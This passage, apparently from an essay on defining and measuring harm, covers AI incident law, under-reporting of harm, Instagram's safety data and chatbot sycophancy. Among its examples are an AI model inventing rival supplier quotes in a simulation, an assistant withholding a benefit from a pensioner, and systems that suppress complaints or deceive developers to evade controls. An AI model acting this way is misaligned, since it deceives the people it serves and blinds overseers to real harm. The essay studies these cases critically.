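One argument is that people care about risk itself. Workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs, and nobody paid these patients for the extra danger. They would have had the same reason to object whether or not the danger later passed.

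The best reply is that after a month in which no one dies, every patient is as well off as they would have been with the extra day in hospital. Counting the risk as well as the deaths also counts the same loss twice. Over 100 months of this policy, about 100 patients die, and adding the million small risks to those deaths would give a total about twice the true loss. Risk can still cause harm of its own if patients know about it and lose sleep, or pay for a private nurse.

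I find no need to settle the word to see why the lucky months matter.

The policy was equally dangerous in all of these months, but a hospital that records only deaths will learn nothing from more than a third of them. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to record near misses, even if near misses are not harms.

### Benefits withheld

A council's AI assistant answers residents' questions about benefits. Because the council has told it to hold down spending, it never mentions a €300 heating allowance that a pensioner could claim. She ends the year €300 poorer than if it had told her. A thief who took €300 from her purse would leave her worse off by the same amount, so on the counterfactual account the omission and the theft are harms of the same size.

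The difficulty is that, by the same comparison, a rich neighbour who could have given her €300 and did not has also harmed her. The same problem arises when Alice decides to keep the golf clubs. The allowance is different because a person legally entitled to money can reasonably expect to get it, and reasonable expectation is the test that Beckers and colleagues use.

This reply makes harm depend on rules that governments can change. If parliament abolishes the allowance, the pensioner is no longer entitled to it, and the assistant's silence stops being a harm even though her house is just as cold. Entitlement also doesn't help when a company delays a useful medical AI for another year of tests. Patients have no right to the AI, but some may die because of the delay. The company may be right to wait, but it can judge this only if it counts those deaths, whether or not it calls them harms.

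### People who would not otherwise have existed

An AI planner compares two water plans for a region. One conserves the groundwater. The other drains it, which makes life easier for fifty years and harder afterwards. The plans lead to different jobs and homes, so people meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. After 150 years, probably nobody alive under one plan would have existed under the other. Parfit, who called this the non-identity problem, asked how many of us could claim we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

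Suppose a million people will have a welfare of 60 each if the region drains the water, and a different million will have 80 each if it conserves the water. The people at 60 have lives worth living and would not have existed if the region had conserved the water. Draining it therefore leaves them no worse off, so it does not harm them under the counterfactual account. A system that only avoided harming individuals would have no reason to save the water for their sake.

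Most people think draining the water is still the worse choice. Parfit agreed, and proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. On this view, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Philosophers who count disease and pain as harms in themselves can go further and say that draining the water harms the people who suffer them.

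A defender of the plan can reply that the future residents have no complaint, because they would not have existed if the region had chosen differently. This is a good argument against calling the plan harmful, but a weak defence of the plan, because total welfare is still 20 million points lower under it.

A social welfare function that adds up welfare handles this case easily, because the total doesn't depend on who the people are. Adding up welfare is harder to defend when a plan also changes the number of people. Ten million people with a welfare of 9 have a higher total than one million with 80, even though their lives may be barely worth living. In a talk, Parfit imagined that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children. No future person would be worse off, because none would exist.

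### Damage to shared goods

When Claude Opus 5.5 invented quotes from competing suppliers in the vending machine simulation, each fake quote cost one supplier a little money. If most purchasing agents did the same in real markets, suppliers would stop believing quotes. Honest buyers could then no longer use a real quote to get a better price, even if no agent had ever lied to them or on their behalf.

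In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI. Like Feinberg, she defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Individual harm sets back the interests of one person, such as a black man misidentified by a biased facial recognition system. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large. In this case, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

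Her other examples are systems that manipulate voters and systems that help officials make decisions. If officials cannot judge whether a system has applied the law correctly, they become less accountable for their decisions. This weakens the rule of law, even for people who never go to court.

Smuha gives three reasons people often fail to challenge such systems. They may not know about the harm or be able to prove its cause (what she calls the knowledge gap problem). They may find their own loss too small to be worth challenging, as with the $3 fee (the threshold problem). And they may consent to a practice because it is convenient for them, even though it affects others (the egocentrism problem). For example, a user who shares her data with an app can help a campaign target people who never consented.

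One can object that society has no welfare of its own. Democracy and trust matter because of what they do for people, including people not yet born, so a complete account of individual losses would already include the effects of damaging them. Adding societal harm would count those losses twice. The category is also vague, which makes it easy to claim that a system one dislikes harms society.

The objection would have some force if welfare could be calculated exactly, but nobody has a complete account of individual losses. A court that requires one person to prove that a voter-targeting system damaged her life will probably not get that proof for a long time. Smuha admits that abstract interests are harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking them into parts, as existing indices of the rule of law do. An AI system could then at least be constrained by one of those parts, such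 as how often an official can explain a decision.

### Wrongs without loss

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your house while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets and breaks nothing. You never find out, and your life goes on exactly as it would have. He has still wronged you by using your home without your permission. Ripstein uses the case to argue against the principle, associated with J.S. Mill, that the state may forbid only conduct that harms other people.

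An AI assistant could read a user's private diary and never use what it learned. Or a purchasing agent could lie to a supplier about a rival quote, only for the supplier to refuse to lower the price. The lie costs the supplier nothing, but the agent has still tried to get money by deception.

Whether these outcomes are harms depends partly on what welfare is. On a hedonist view, the user in the diary case is no worse off, because she feels no different. On a simple desire theory, she is worse off if she wanted nobody to read it, even if she never learns that somebody has. People who find this implausible can say that the assistant's conduct was objectionable because it wronged her, even though it didn't harm her.

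This seems the better description. A formula that multiplies a penalty by the size of the loss gives zero for a wrong that causes no loss, however large the penalty. Someone who wants an AI system to avoid such wrongs therefore has to forbid them directly, for example with a constraint against lying.

### Losing work to a competitor

A freelance translator earns €30,000 a year. When an AI translation program appears, she has to cut her prices by a third to keep her clients, and she now earns €20,000 for the same work. She would be better off if the program did not exist, so on the counterfactual account its introduction harmed her.

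Economists usually leave such losses out of the costs of a new product. They call them pecuniary externalities, meaning effects on other people that come about through prices. The translator's clients now keep the €10,000 she lost, saving €50 each. Factory smoke that makes the neighbours ill, by contrast, harms them directly, and nobody gains what they lose. In an ideal competitive market, price changes like the translator's add no waste of their own, and the program also lets people translate documents they could not previously afford to have translated.

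There is also a moral reason for leaving such losses out. Mill pointed out that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He thought society should protect the losers only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If losing customers gave a firm grounds to stop a rival, candle makers could have stopped the electric light.

But the economic argument depends on conditions that often don't hold. Like the Kaldor–Hicks test, it treats a euro as equally valuable to everyone. If the clients have €50,000 a year each and welfare is the log of income, they would have to save about €20,300 between them, rather than €10,000, to make up for the translator's loss.

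It also assumes that people can insure themselves against bad luck and borrow when they need to. In 1986, Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when markets are incomplete or people lack information, effects through prices can make the whole economy less efficient. The translator could not buy insurance against AI when she chose her profession. If many people in her position sell their homes at once, house prices fall, and banks may refuse loans to neighbours whose jobs are safe.

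If the translator loses her work altogether, the standard argument treats her time as available for other useful work. This is reasonable if she soon finds some, but if she is unemployed for two years, her time is wasted and she may also lose her health or confidence, with no offsetting gain to clients. A town that loses its main employer can have thousands of such cases at once.

Job loss from fair competition therefore seems best counted as a harm, though not usually a wrong. A government can accept the harm for the sake of the gains and compensate the people who bear it. Leaving their losses out of the calculation means assuming, without checking, that the gains outweigh them.

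The argument also holds only if sellers compete. When they stop, a higher price does more than move money from one person to another, as a lawsuit over rents shows.

### Software that sets rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In lawsuits that began in 2022, renters alleged that competing landlords gave the software private data on their rents and occupancy, then used its recommendations to charge more than they could have under competition. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024 with the attorneys general of eight states. The department also claimed that RealPage pushed landlords to accept recommendations automatically, as Williams reported in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* (2025). RealPage and the landlords deny wrongdoing.

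A building with 100 flats shows who would lose. Under competition, each flat rents for $1,500 a month and costs the landlord $300 to keep occupied. The software recommends $1,575. At that rent, two tenants leave and their flats stay empty. The most they would have paid was $1,537.50 on average.

| Effect per month | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 98 remaining tenants pay $75 more each | −$7,350 for tenants |
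| Two tenants lose the surplus from their flats | −$75 for tenants |
| Landlord's profit | +$4,950 |
| Total surplus | −$2,475 |

A system that maximised profit would count the rent increase as a success. One that maximised total surplus would reject it, but would count only a third of the tenants' loss, because it treats the rest as a transfer to the landlord. If all 100 tenants had stayed, total surplus would not have changed.

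The loss is also hard for a tenant to see, because she doesn't know what she would have paid under competition and her neighbours' rents are high too. If the allegations are true, she has suffered individual harm in Smuha's terms, and tenants as a group have suffered collective harm. The loss of competition is arguably also a societal harm, because it affects people who might want to rent in future.

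In 2024, the White House estimated that such pricing tools cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. In the renters' case, International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a competitive rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month. The harm would be widespread, and for many tenants it would not be trivial.

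RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025. According to ProPublica, it agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' shared, non-public data to recommend rents. It also agreed to stop training its models on data from active leases. It did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could mostly continue operating as before.

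The renters' class action has produced more money. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. International Business Times UK calculates that about $221.7 million will be left after legal fees and other approved deductions, but before administration costs. This remainder is about 6% of the White House's estimate for 2023 alone, though the estimate also covers landlords who are not part of these settlements. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim, and the minimum first payment is $10. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and the renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue.

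### Where courts and legislators draw the line

The renters could sue because they said they had lost money. Losing money is a clear example of a concrete injury, which a plaintiff must have to bring a case in US federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a less obvious injury. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked the 8,185 people in the class action as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*.

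The court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 people could sue for damages over the false alerts. It compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that is never sent, reasoning that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone" (quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss). A risk of future harm can support a request for a court order to prevent it, but the risk alone cannot support a claim for damages. The court left open whether a person could recover damages for distress caused by the risk. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) notes that these plaintiffs had presented no evidence of such distress.

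The ruling still allows claims for some wrongs that cause no loss. The 1,853 did not have to prove that anyone had refused them credit, because their injury resembled defamation, for which courts have long allowed claims without proof of further damage. The same approach would probably allow a claim against Ripstein's uninvited sleeper, since courts have long recognized trespass as a wrong too. But a legislature cannot make every breach of a new rule count as an injury. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that violating a duty owed to a particular person had historically been enough to let that person sue.

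Rules for reporting AI incidents can cover more than courts do, because nobody needs to win damages. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
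- serious harm to property or the environment

Once Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The part of the definition that covers fundamental rights is the widest, because a breach can count even if no one loses money or falls ill. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised the definition as vague. For example, it does not specify whether 10 million losses of $3 add up to serious harm to property.

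The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a broader scheme. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system leads to actual harm. Harm includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so it includes near misses. In their notes, Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property, and they recognise that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

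California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern much larger events. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The deaths, injuries or losses must come from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An earlier version of the New York bill set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the final figure as more than 50.

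SB 53's $1 billion threshold is a total, so it could in principle cover small losses to many people. A fee that took more than $100 from each of 10 million customers would exceed it, but the losses would have to come from a single incident of a kind that the law lists. The estimated cost of algorithmic rent-setting is above the threshold, but it comes from many separate leases. The law also covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and rent-setting software almost certainly took far fewer.

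SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if nobody is hurt. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments had narrowed some of the other kinds to cases that result in harm.

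The table applies the wording of each rule to the six kinds of outcome. Courts and regulators have not decided most of these cases.

| Outcome | Damages after *TransUnion* | EU serious incident | OECD | SB 53 and RAISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small losses to many people | Yes, if each person lost money | Unclear | Incident | Only above $1 billion, in a single listed incident |
| Risk that never materialises | No | No | Hazard | Under SB 53, if a model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk |
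| Benefits withheld | If the law entitled the person to them | If it breaches fundamental rights law or seriously harms health | If it breaches rights or harms health | No, unless a listed incident passes the threshold |
| People who would not otherwise have existed | No | Only as serious environmental harm | Only as harm to the environment or a community | No |
| Damage to shared goods | Rarely, since each plaintiff needs a personal injury | If it breaches fundamental rights law or seriously disrupts infrastructure | Incident, as harm to a community or to critical functions such as elections | No |
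| Wrongs without loss | If courts have traditionally recognised a similar wrong | If it breaches fundamental rights law | If it breaches protected rights | No |

The narrow scope of the state laws is defensible. They aim to prevent disasters, and if developers had to report every unfair fee, a report about a serious danger might be overlooked. But people may treat a law's definition as a complete list of what can go wrong, when a company could report no critical safety incidents in a year when its models helped raise the rent on millions of homes.

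Smuha would fill part of the gap with tools from environmental law, which often lets people act without proving that pollution has injured them. Before using an AI system, public bodies would have to publish an assessment of its effects on society, and residents could comment. An independent agency would monitor the effects afterwards. Anyone could go to court if a public body skipped the assessment, even if the system had not harmed them.

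In the bus case, these tools would have given the passengers a chance to object before the city closed the route. After the closure, they would have few grounds to sue, because they had no contract and no legal right to the service. A pensioner who can no longer reach the park has not obviously suffered serious harm to her health, so the EU definition probably does not cover her loss. The OECD definition seems wide enough to cover it, because it includes harm to communities, and its notes list people living in the same area as one kind of community.

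## Experienced, reported and recorded harm

The bus passengers never complained, so even a city that used the OECD's broad definition of an incident would have had nothing to record. Experienced harm is harm a person lives through, whether or not they tell anyone. It becomes reported harm when someone submits a report of it to a company, an authority or a register, and recorded harm when that body accepts the report and counts it under its own definitions. The amounts of experienced, reported and recorded harm can differ by a factor of thousands.

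### From a loss to a record

A simple formula gives the number of people whose harm ends up in the record:

recorded harm = N × n × b × r × a

A harm affects N people, and a share n of them notice it. Of the people who notice, a share b blame the right cause. Of those, a share r report the harm, and the receiving body accepts a share a of the reports.

| Step | Who drops out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
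| Noticing (n) | People who cannot see what they have lost | A tenant who doesn't know what her rent would be under competition |
| Blaming the right cause (b) | People who blame themselves, bad luck or someone else | A job applicant who thinks she interviewed badly, when a faulty program gave her a low score |
| Reporting (r) | People who expect nothing to come of it, have little to gain or fear the consequences | A teenager who thinks her parents will take away her phone |
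| Acceptance (a) | People whose complaint does not fit the categories | A pensioner who reports loneliness to an office that counts only late buses |

In the earlier example, a payment company's AI system adds $3 a year to each of 10 million customers' bills. If 10% of them notice, half of those blame the system, 2% of those complain and the company accepts a quarter of the complaints, the record contains 2,500 people, or one in 4,000. These rates are invented, but even if 30% of people remained after each of the four steps, the record would contain fewer than 1% of the customers.

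A change in the total does not show which of the five numbers changed. If the company moves its complaint form to a hard-to-find page and this halves r, recorded harm falls to 1,250, although the customers lose as much as before. If a newspaper article about the fee doubles n, recorded harm rises to 5,000.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Suppose closing one bus route affects 300 people on an estate, 1% of whom complain, and closing another affects 50 people in a suburb, 20% of whom complain. The council gets three complaints from the estate and ten from the suburb. An AI system that prioritised the route with the most complaints would restore the suburb's service first.

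Researchers can sometimes estimate how many reports are missing. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) examines reports to New York City's parks department about problems such as fallen trees. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that it exists, so the time until others report the same tree shows how readily people in that area report problems. The paper found large differences between neighbourhoods. The method requires that several people can report the same problem, so it doesn't work for a message that only one person reads.

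### What Instagram's users said

In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of its users about bad experiences on the app. The results are in an internal report by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit. Instagram called the survey BEEF, after its "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". The researchers wanted a consistent measure because user reports, interviews and app store reviews came from different people in different ways and were hard to compare.

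The survey covered 22 issues. Every respondent said whether each of five issues, chosen at random, had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never. In the last seven days, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five. The share who had experienced at least one of the 22 in that time was presumably higher.

Arturo Bejar compared such answers with what users reported to the company. He led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that 51% of users had a negative experience each week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down.

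| Of 1,000,000 users in a week | People |
| --- | --- |
| Have a bad experience | 510,000 |
| Report it | 5,100 |
| Get the content removed | 102 |

For every 5,000 people who had a bad experience, one got something removed. These figures cover only people who noticed a problem, so they leave out, for example, anyone who believed a false post.

The 510,000 also include people with fairly minor complaints. The survey included questions about seeing too many adverts, app crashes and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. Some of these problems, such as crashes, can't be fixed by taking content down. If half of the 510,000 had only problems like these, the reporting rate among the rest would be 2%, which is still very low.

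Even when the reporting rate is low, users may be responding in other ways. In the survey, the most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, followed by closing Instagram. A girl who blocks a harasser may have solved her problem without leaving a report. Talking to a parent or close friend was one of the least common responses, so parents' complaints would not make up for the missing reports.

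The most widely quoted numbers concern children, and Instagram's researchers later lowered at least one of them. They revised the share of 13–15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the last week from 24.4% to 13%. Bejar also gave early figures for this age group of 21.8% for being bullied and 39.4% for feeling worse after comparing themselves with others. The survey report gives lower rates for both: 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls for bullying, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls for comparison. Those two early figures were therefore probably too high as well.

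Other weaknesses remain after the revision. Age was the last question, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it. People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which would inflate a seven-day count. But the 13% figure would matter even if it were much too high. At a third of that rate, about one child in 23 would still receive an unwanted sexual advance each week.

Bejar's earlier work suggests that a company can greatly change the reporting rate. When his team at Facebook first offered teenagers a tool for dealing with bullying and harassment, 11% of the 13–14-year-olds who started it finished. The team worked with teenagers to rewrite the questions in their own words, and widened the range of problems it covered. The final version had more steps, but 82% completed it. According to Bejar, the tools were gone by 2019. In 2023 he wrote that he still could not find a way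 for a minor to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances.

### Counting views of rule-breaking content

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, uses a different measure in its public reports. Meta defines prevalence as

prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content / estimated total views

Reviewers label a sample of views according to Meta's rules. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the rules.

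This measure does not depend on anyone noticing a problem or filling in a form, so it avoids several of the steps at which people drop out. It counts views rather than posts because a post that nobody sees does little damage. Reviewers can also recognise a scam or false claim that fooled the people who saw it, which a survey of those people would miss.

A large share of users can have bad experiences even when prevalence is very low. Suppose a teenager views 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week. At a prevalence of 0.1%, she would see about two rule-breaking posts a week on average. If such posts were spread at random among users like her, 88% of those users would see at least one in a week.

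The measure also leaves out much of what upset users in the survey. It excludes private conversations, yet 68.6% of those who had received unwanted sexual advances in the last week said the advances came through direct messages or chat. It also excludes content that upsets people without breaking a rule. When Bejar worked at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems that people reported did not violate company policy, so even perfect enforcement of the rules would not have helped most of the people who reported them.

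Prevalence can also change when the harm does not. If Instagram adds harmless videos and people watch twice as much, prevalence halves even though they see the same amount of rule-breaking content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) show that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in a quarter, which Meta attributes to better training for reviewers and changes in how it labels samples.

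Bejar wanted companies to publish survey results alongside prevalence figures, for instance by telling investors each quarter what percentage of teenagers had received unwanted sexual advances. He argued that Meta manages by its metrics, so a problem it doesn't measure gets no staff or attention.

In reply to Bejar's 2023 testimony, Meta said that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led it to add features such as warnings before people post hurtful comments. This is a fair point, since the company did measure experienced harm and use the results. Instagram had also put the survey questions to a group of users who had not received its recent well-being changes. Comparing them with other users showed that the changes had reduced complaints about violent images, but that worries about data privacy had increased. Bejar's complaint, however, was that Meta told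 the public about the lower number.

### The New Mexico case

A trial in New Mexico examined what Meta knew and what it said publicly. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by making misleading statements and taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It imposed a $375 million penalty for thousands of violations. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* reports that jurors considered specific statements Meta's executives made about safety. Meta's lawyers said the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, but acknowledged that some gets through. Meta said it would appeal.

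In addition to relying on children who came forward, the state had investigators open accounts posing as children and document the sexual solicitations they received and what Meta did about them. Such a test can show that a danger exists without a victim's report, but not how many children encounter it.

In a second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers blocked roads and polluted rivers. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right comparable to clean air. Biedscheid ruled against the company on 6 August. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that he compared the platforms' effects to factory pollution that spreads to families, schools, hospitals and the police. This approach suits diffuse harm because the state did not have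 to prove what happened to each child.

Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that $420 million of the $567 million is for treating the harm. The judge also ordered closer review of reports of child sexual abuse, limits on teenagers' monthly use and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year for five years, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). But the judge refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because of constitutional protections for speech. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) adds that the measures cover only children in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline to introduce them, and nobody yet knows how well they would work. Meta is appealing this ruling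 too.

Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle similar claims by 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. New Mexico did not join the settlement (Common Dreams, *'Historic Day'*). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and can report concerns directly to the states. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute, who expects the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the audits would give regulators a better record of harm to teenagers, but parents could not see it.

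### Police records and victim surveys

Criminologists have studied the same gap for much longer. In the US National Crime Victimization Survey, interviewers ask people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. In 2023, the police heard about roughly 45% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. If a police force failed to record a third of the violent crimes reported to it, its figures would include about 30% of all violent crimes.

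In 2014, the police inspectorate for England and Wales checked whether forces had recorded the crimes that people reported to them. Its report, *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Forces had also wrongly cancelled some crime records, including those of more than 200 rapes in the sample that inspectors examined.

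Among police staff who made recording decisions, 39% told the inspectorate that performance targets and other pressures were distorting those decisions. Heavy workloads, poor supervision and ignorance of the rules also played a part, so we can't attribute the whole 19% to targets. After the inspection, forces recorded crime more carefully. Recorded violence rose sharply over the following years, while the national victim survey showed no comparable increase. Anyone who judged the police by their own records would have taken this improvement in recording as a sign that they were failing.

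New York's police department introduced Compstat in 1994. At its meetings, senior officers questioned local commanders about the latest crime figures, and a commander whose figures went up could lose the post. John Eterno and Eli Silverman later surveyed retired senior officers, and more than 100 said that the pressure had led colleagues to manipulate the figures. Some described searching eBay for a lower price for stolen goods, so that a theft fell below $1,000 and no longer counted as a major crime, which lowers a in the formula. Others said that officers had visited victims and persuaded them to drop or change their complaints, which lowers r.

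But most of New York's fall in crime was real. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with sources the police did not control, such as health department counts of homicides and insurers' counts of stolen cars, and found that the independent counts had fallen about as much as the police figures. Pursuing a target can therefore improve real outcomes while also distorting the figures used to measure them, and only an independent source can show how much of the recorded improvement is real.

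Victim surveys have flaws too. They leave out murder, and they usually exclude prisoners and homeless people. For many years, the crime survey of England and Wales counted at most five repeated incidents of the same kind against the same person. This stopped a few extreme answers from swinging the total, but a woman whose partner attacked her fifty times in a year added no more to the total than a woman whose partner attacked her five times.

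### Reducing reports instead of harm

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished reducing reported crimes from actually preventing crime, and improving a person's reported life satisfaction from helping them live a good life. The danger is that the first goal in each pair is easier to measure and therefore easier for a machine learning system to pursue, since the system can try many strategies and keep those that raise its score.

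A system that works only to lower recorded harm has an incentive to discourage reporting. Halving either N or r halves the recorded total, but halving N might take years of work on poverty, policing and street lighting, while halving r might take only a longer form, a chatbot that explains why a complaint is unlikely to succeed, or a rumour that the police never investigate burglaries. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and the damage is unusually hard to detect because the strategy removes the reports that would reveal it.

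Christiano imagined law enforcement that reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, at first by doing its job better and eventually by hiding its failures and manipulating citizens. He expected people to notice such problems for a while and respond with better measures and new restrictions. This would get harder as the automated systems became more complex, he expected, until people depended on other automated systems to find out what was going wrong. The essay is a scenario rather than evidence, but under Compstat, police officers facing pressure had already found several of these strategies without AI.

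### Harm that the person approves of

Everyone considered so far would object if they knew what had happened to them. But people can also be harmed by something they like and would recommend to others. They rarely complain about such harm, and may even give its source a good rating.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

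The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The team drew its conclusions from automatic summaries of clusters of similar conversations, rather than from reading users' conversations.

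| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

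In the most worrying cases, the chatbot confirmed users' fears that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or told them that they really were prophets. It usually agreed with what users already believed and rarely invented something. In other cases, users copied a message from the chatbot word for word and sent it to a partner or relative. Some regretted it immediately, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it.

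Some of these people come back to complain, but people with a lasting false belief do not, because they haven't noticed anything wrong, so a count of complaints misses them. Users may even record the harm as a benefit. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would be rewarding some of the behaviour that the study warns about. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering answer on invented test prompts.

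The study covers only one company's chatbot and examines each conversation in isolation, so it has no data on what users did afterwards. Users chose which conversations to rate, and those who did may differ from other users. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether this was because the model, the users or their rating habits had changed.

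A few months before most of that rise, an OpenAI update showed that using ratings in training can make a model flatter its users. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. People posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and chose to release the update, which it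 later called the wrong decision.

The public noticed the problem within days because the flattery was so blatant that people laughed at it. If the update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, the ratings would probably have gone up and few people would have complained.

### Wanting, feeling and remembering

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had a vocabulary for such cases. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in a person's choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. If u(t) is how a person feels at moment t, the total for an episode that runs from 0 to T is

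experienced utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

People sometimes choose an experience that involves more total pain, partly because they choose based on memory. In an experiment from 1993, Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and others asked 32 people to hold a hand in painfully cold water. In one trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The other trial began the same way but lasted 30 seconds longer, while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When the participants had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one.

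Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 at 14°C and falls steadily to 5 during the extra half-minute. Summed second by second, the pain totals 480 in the short trial and 675 in the long one. But people seem to judge such an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end. The average of those two is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less painful despite its higher total.

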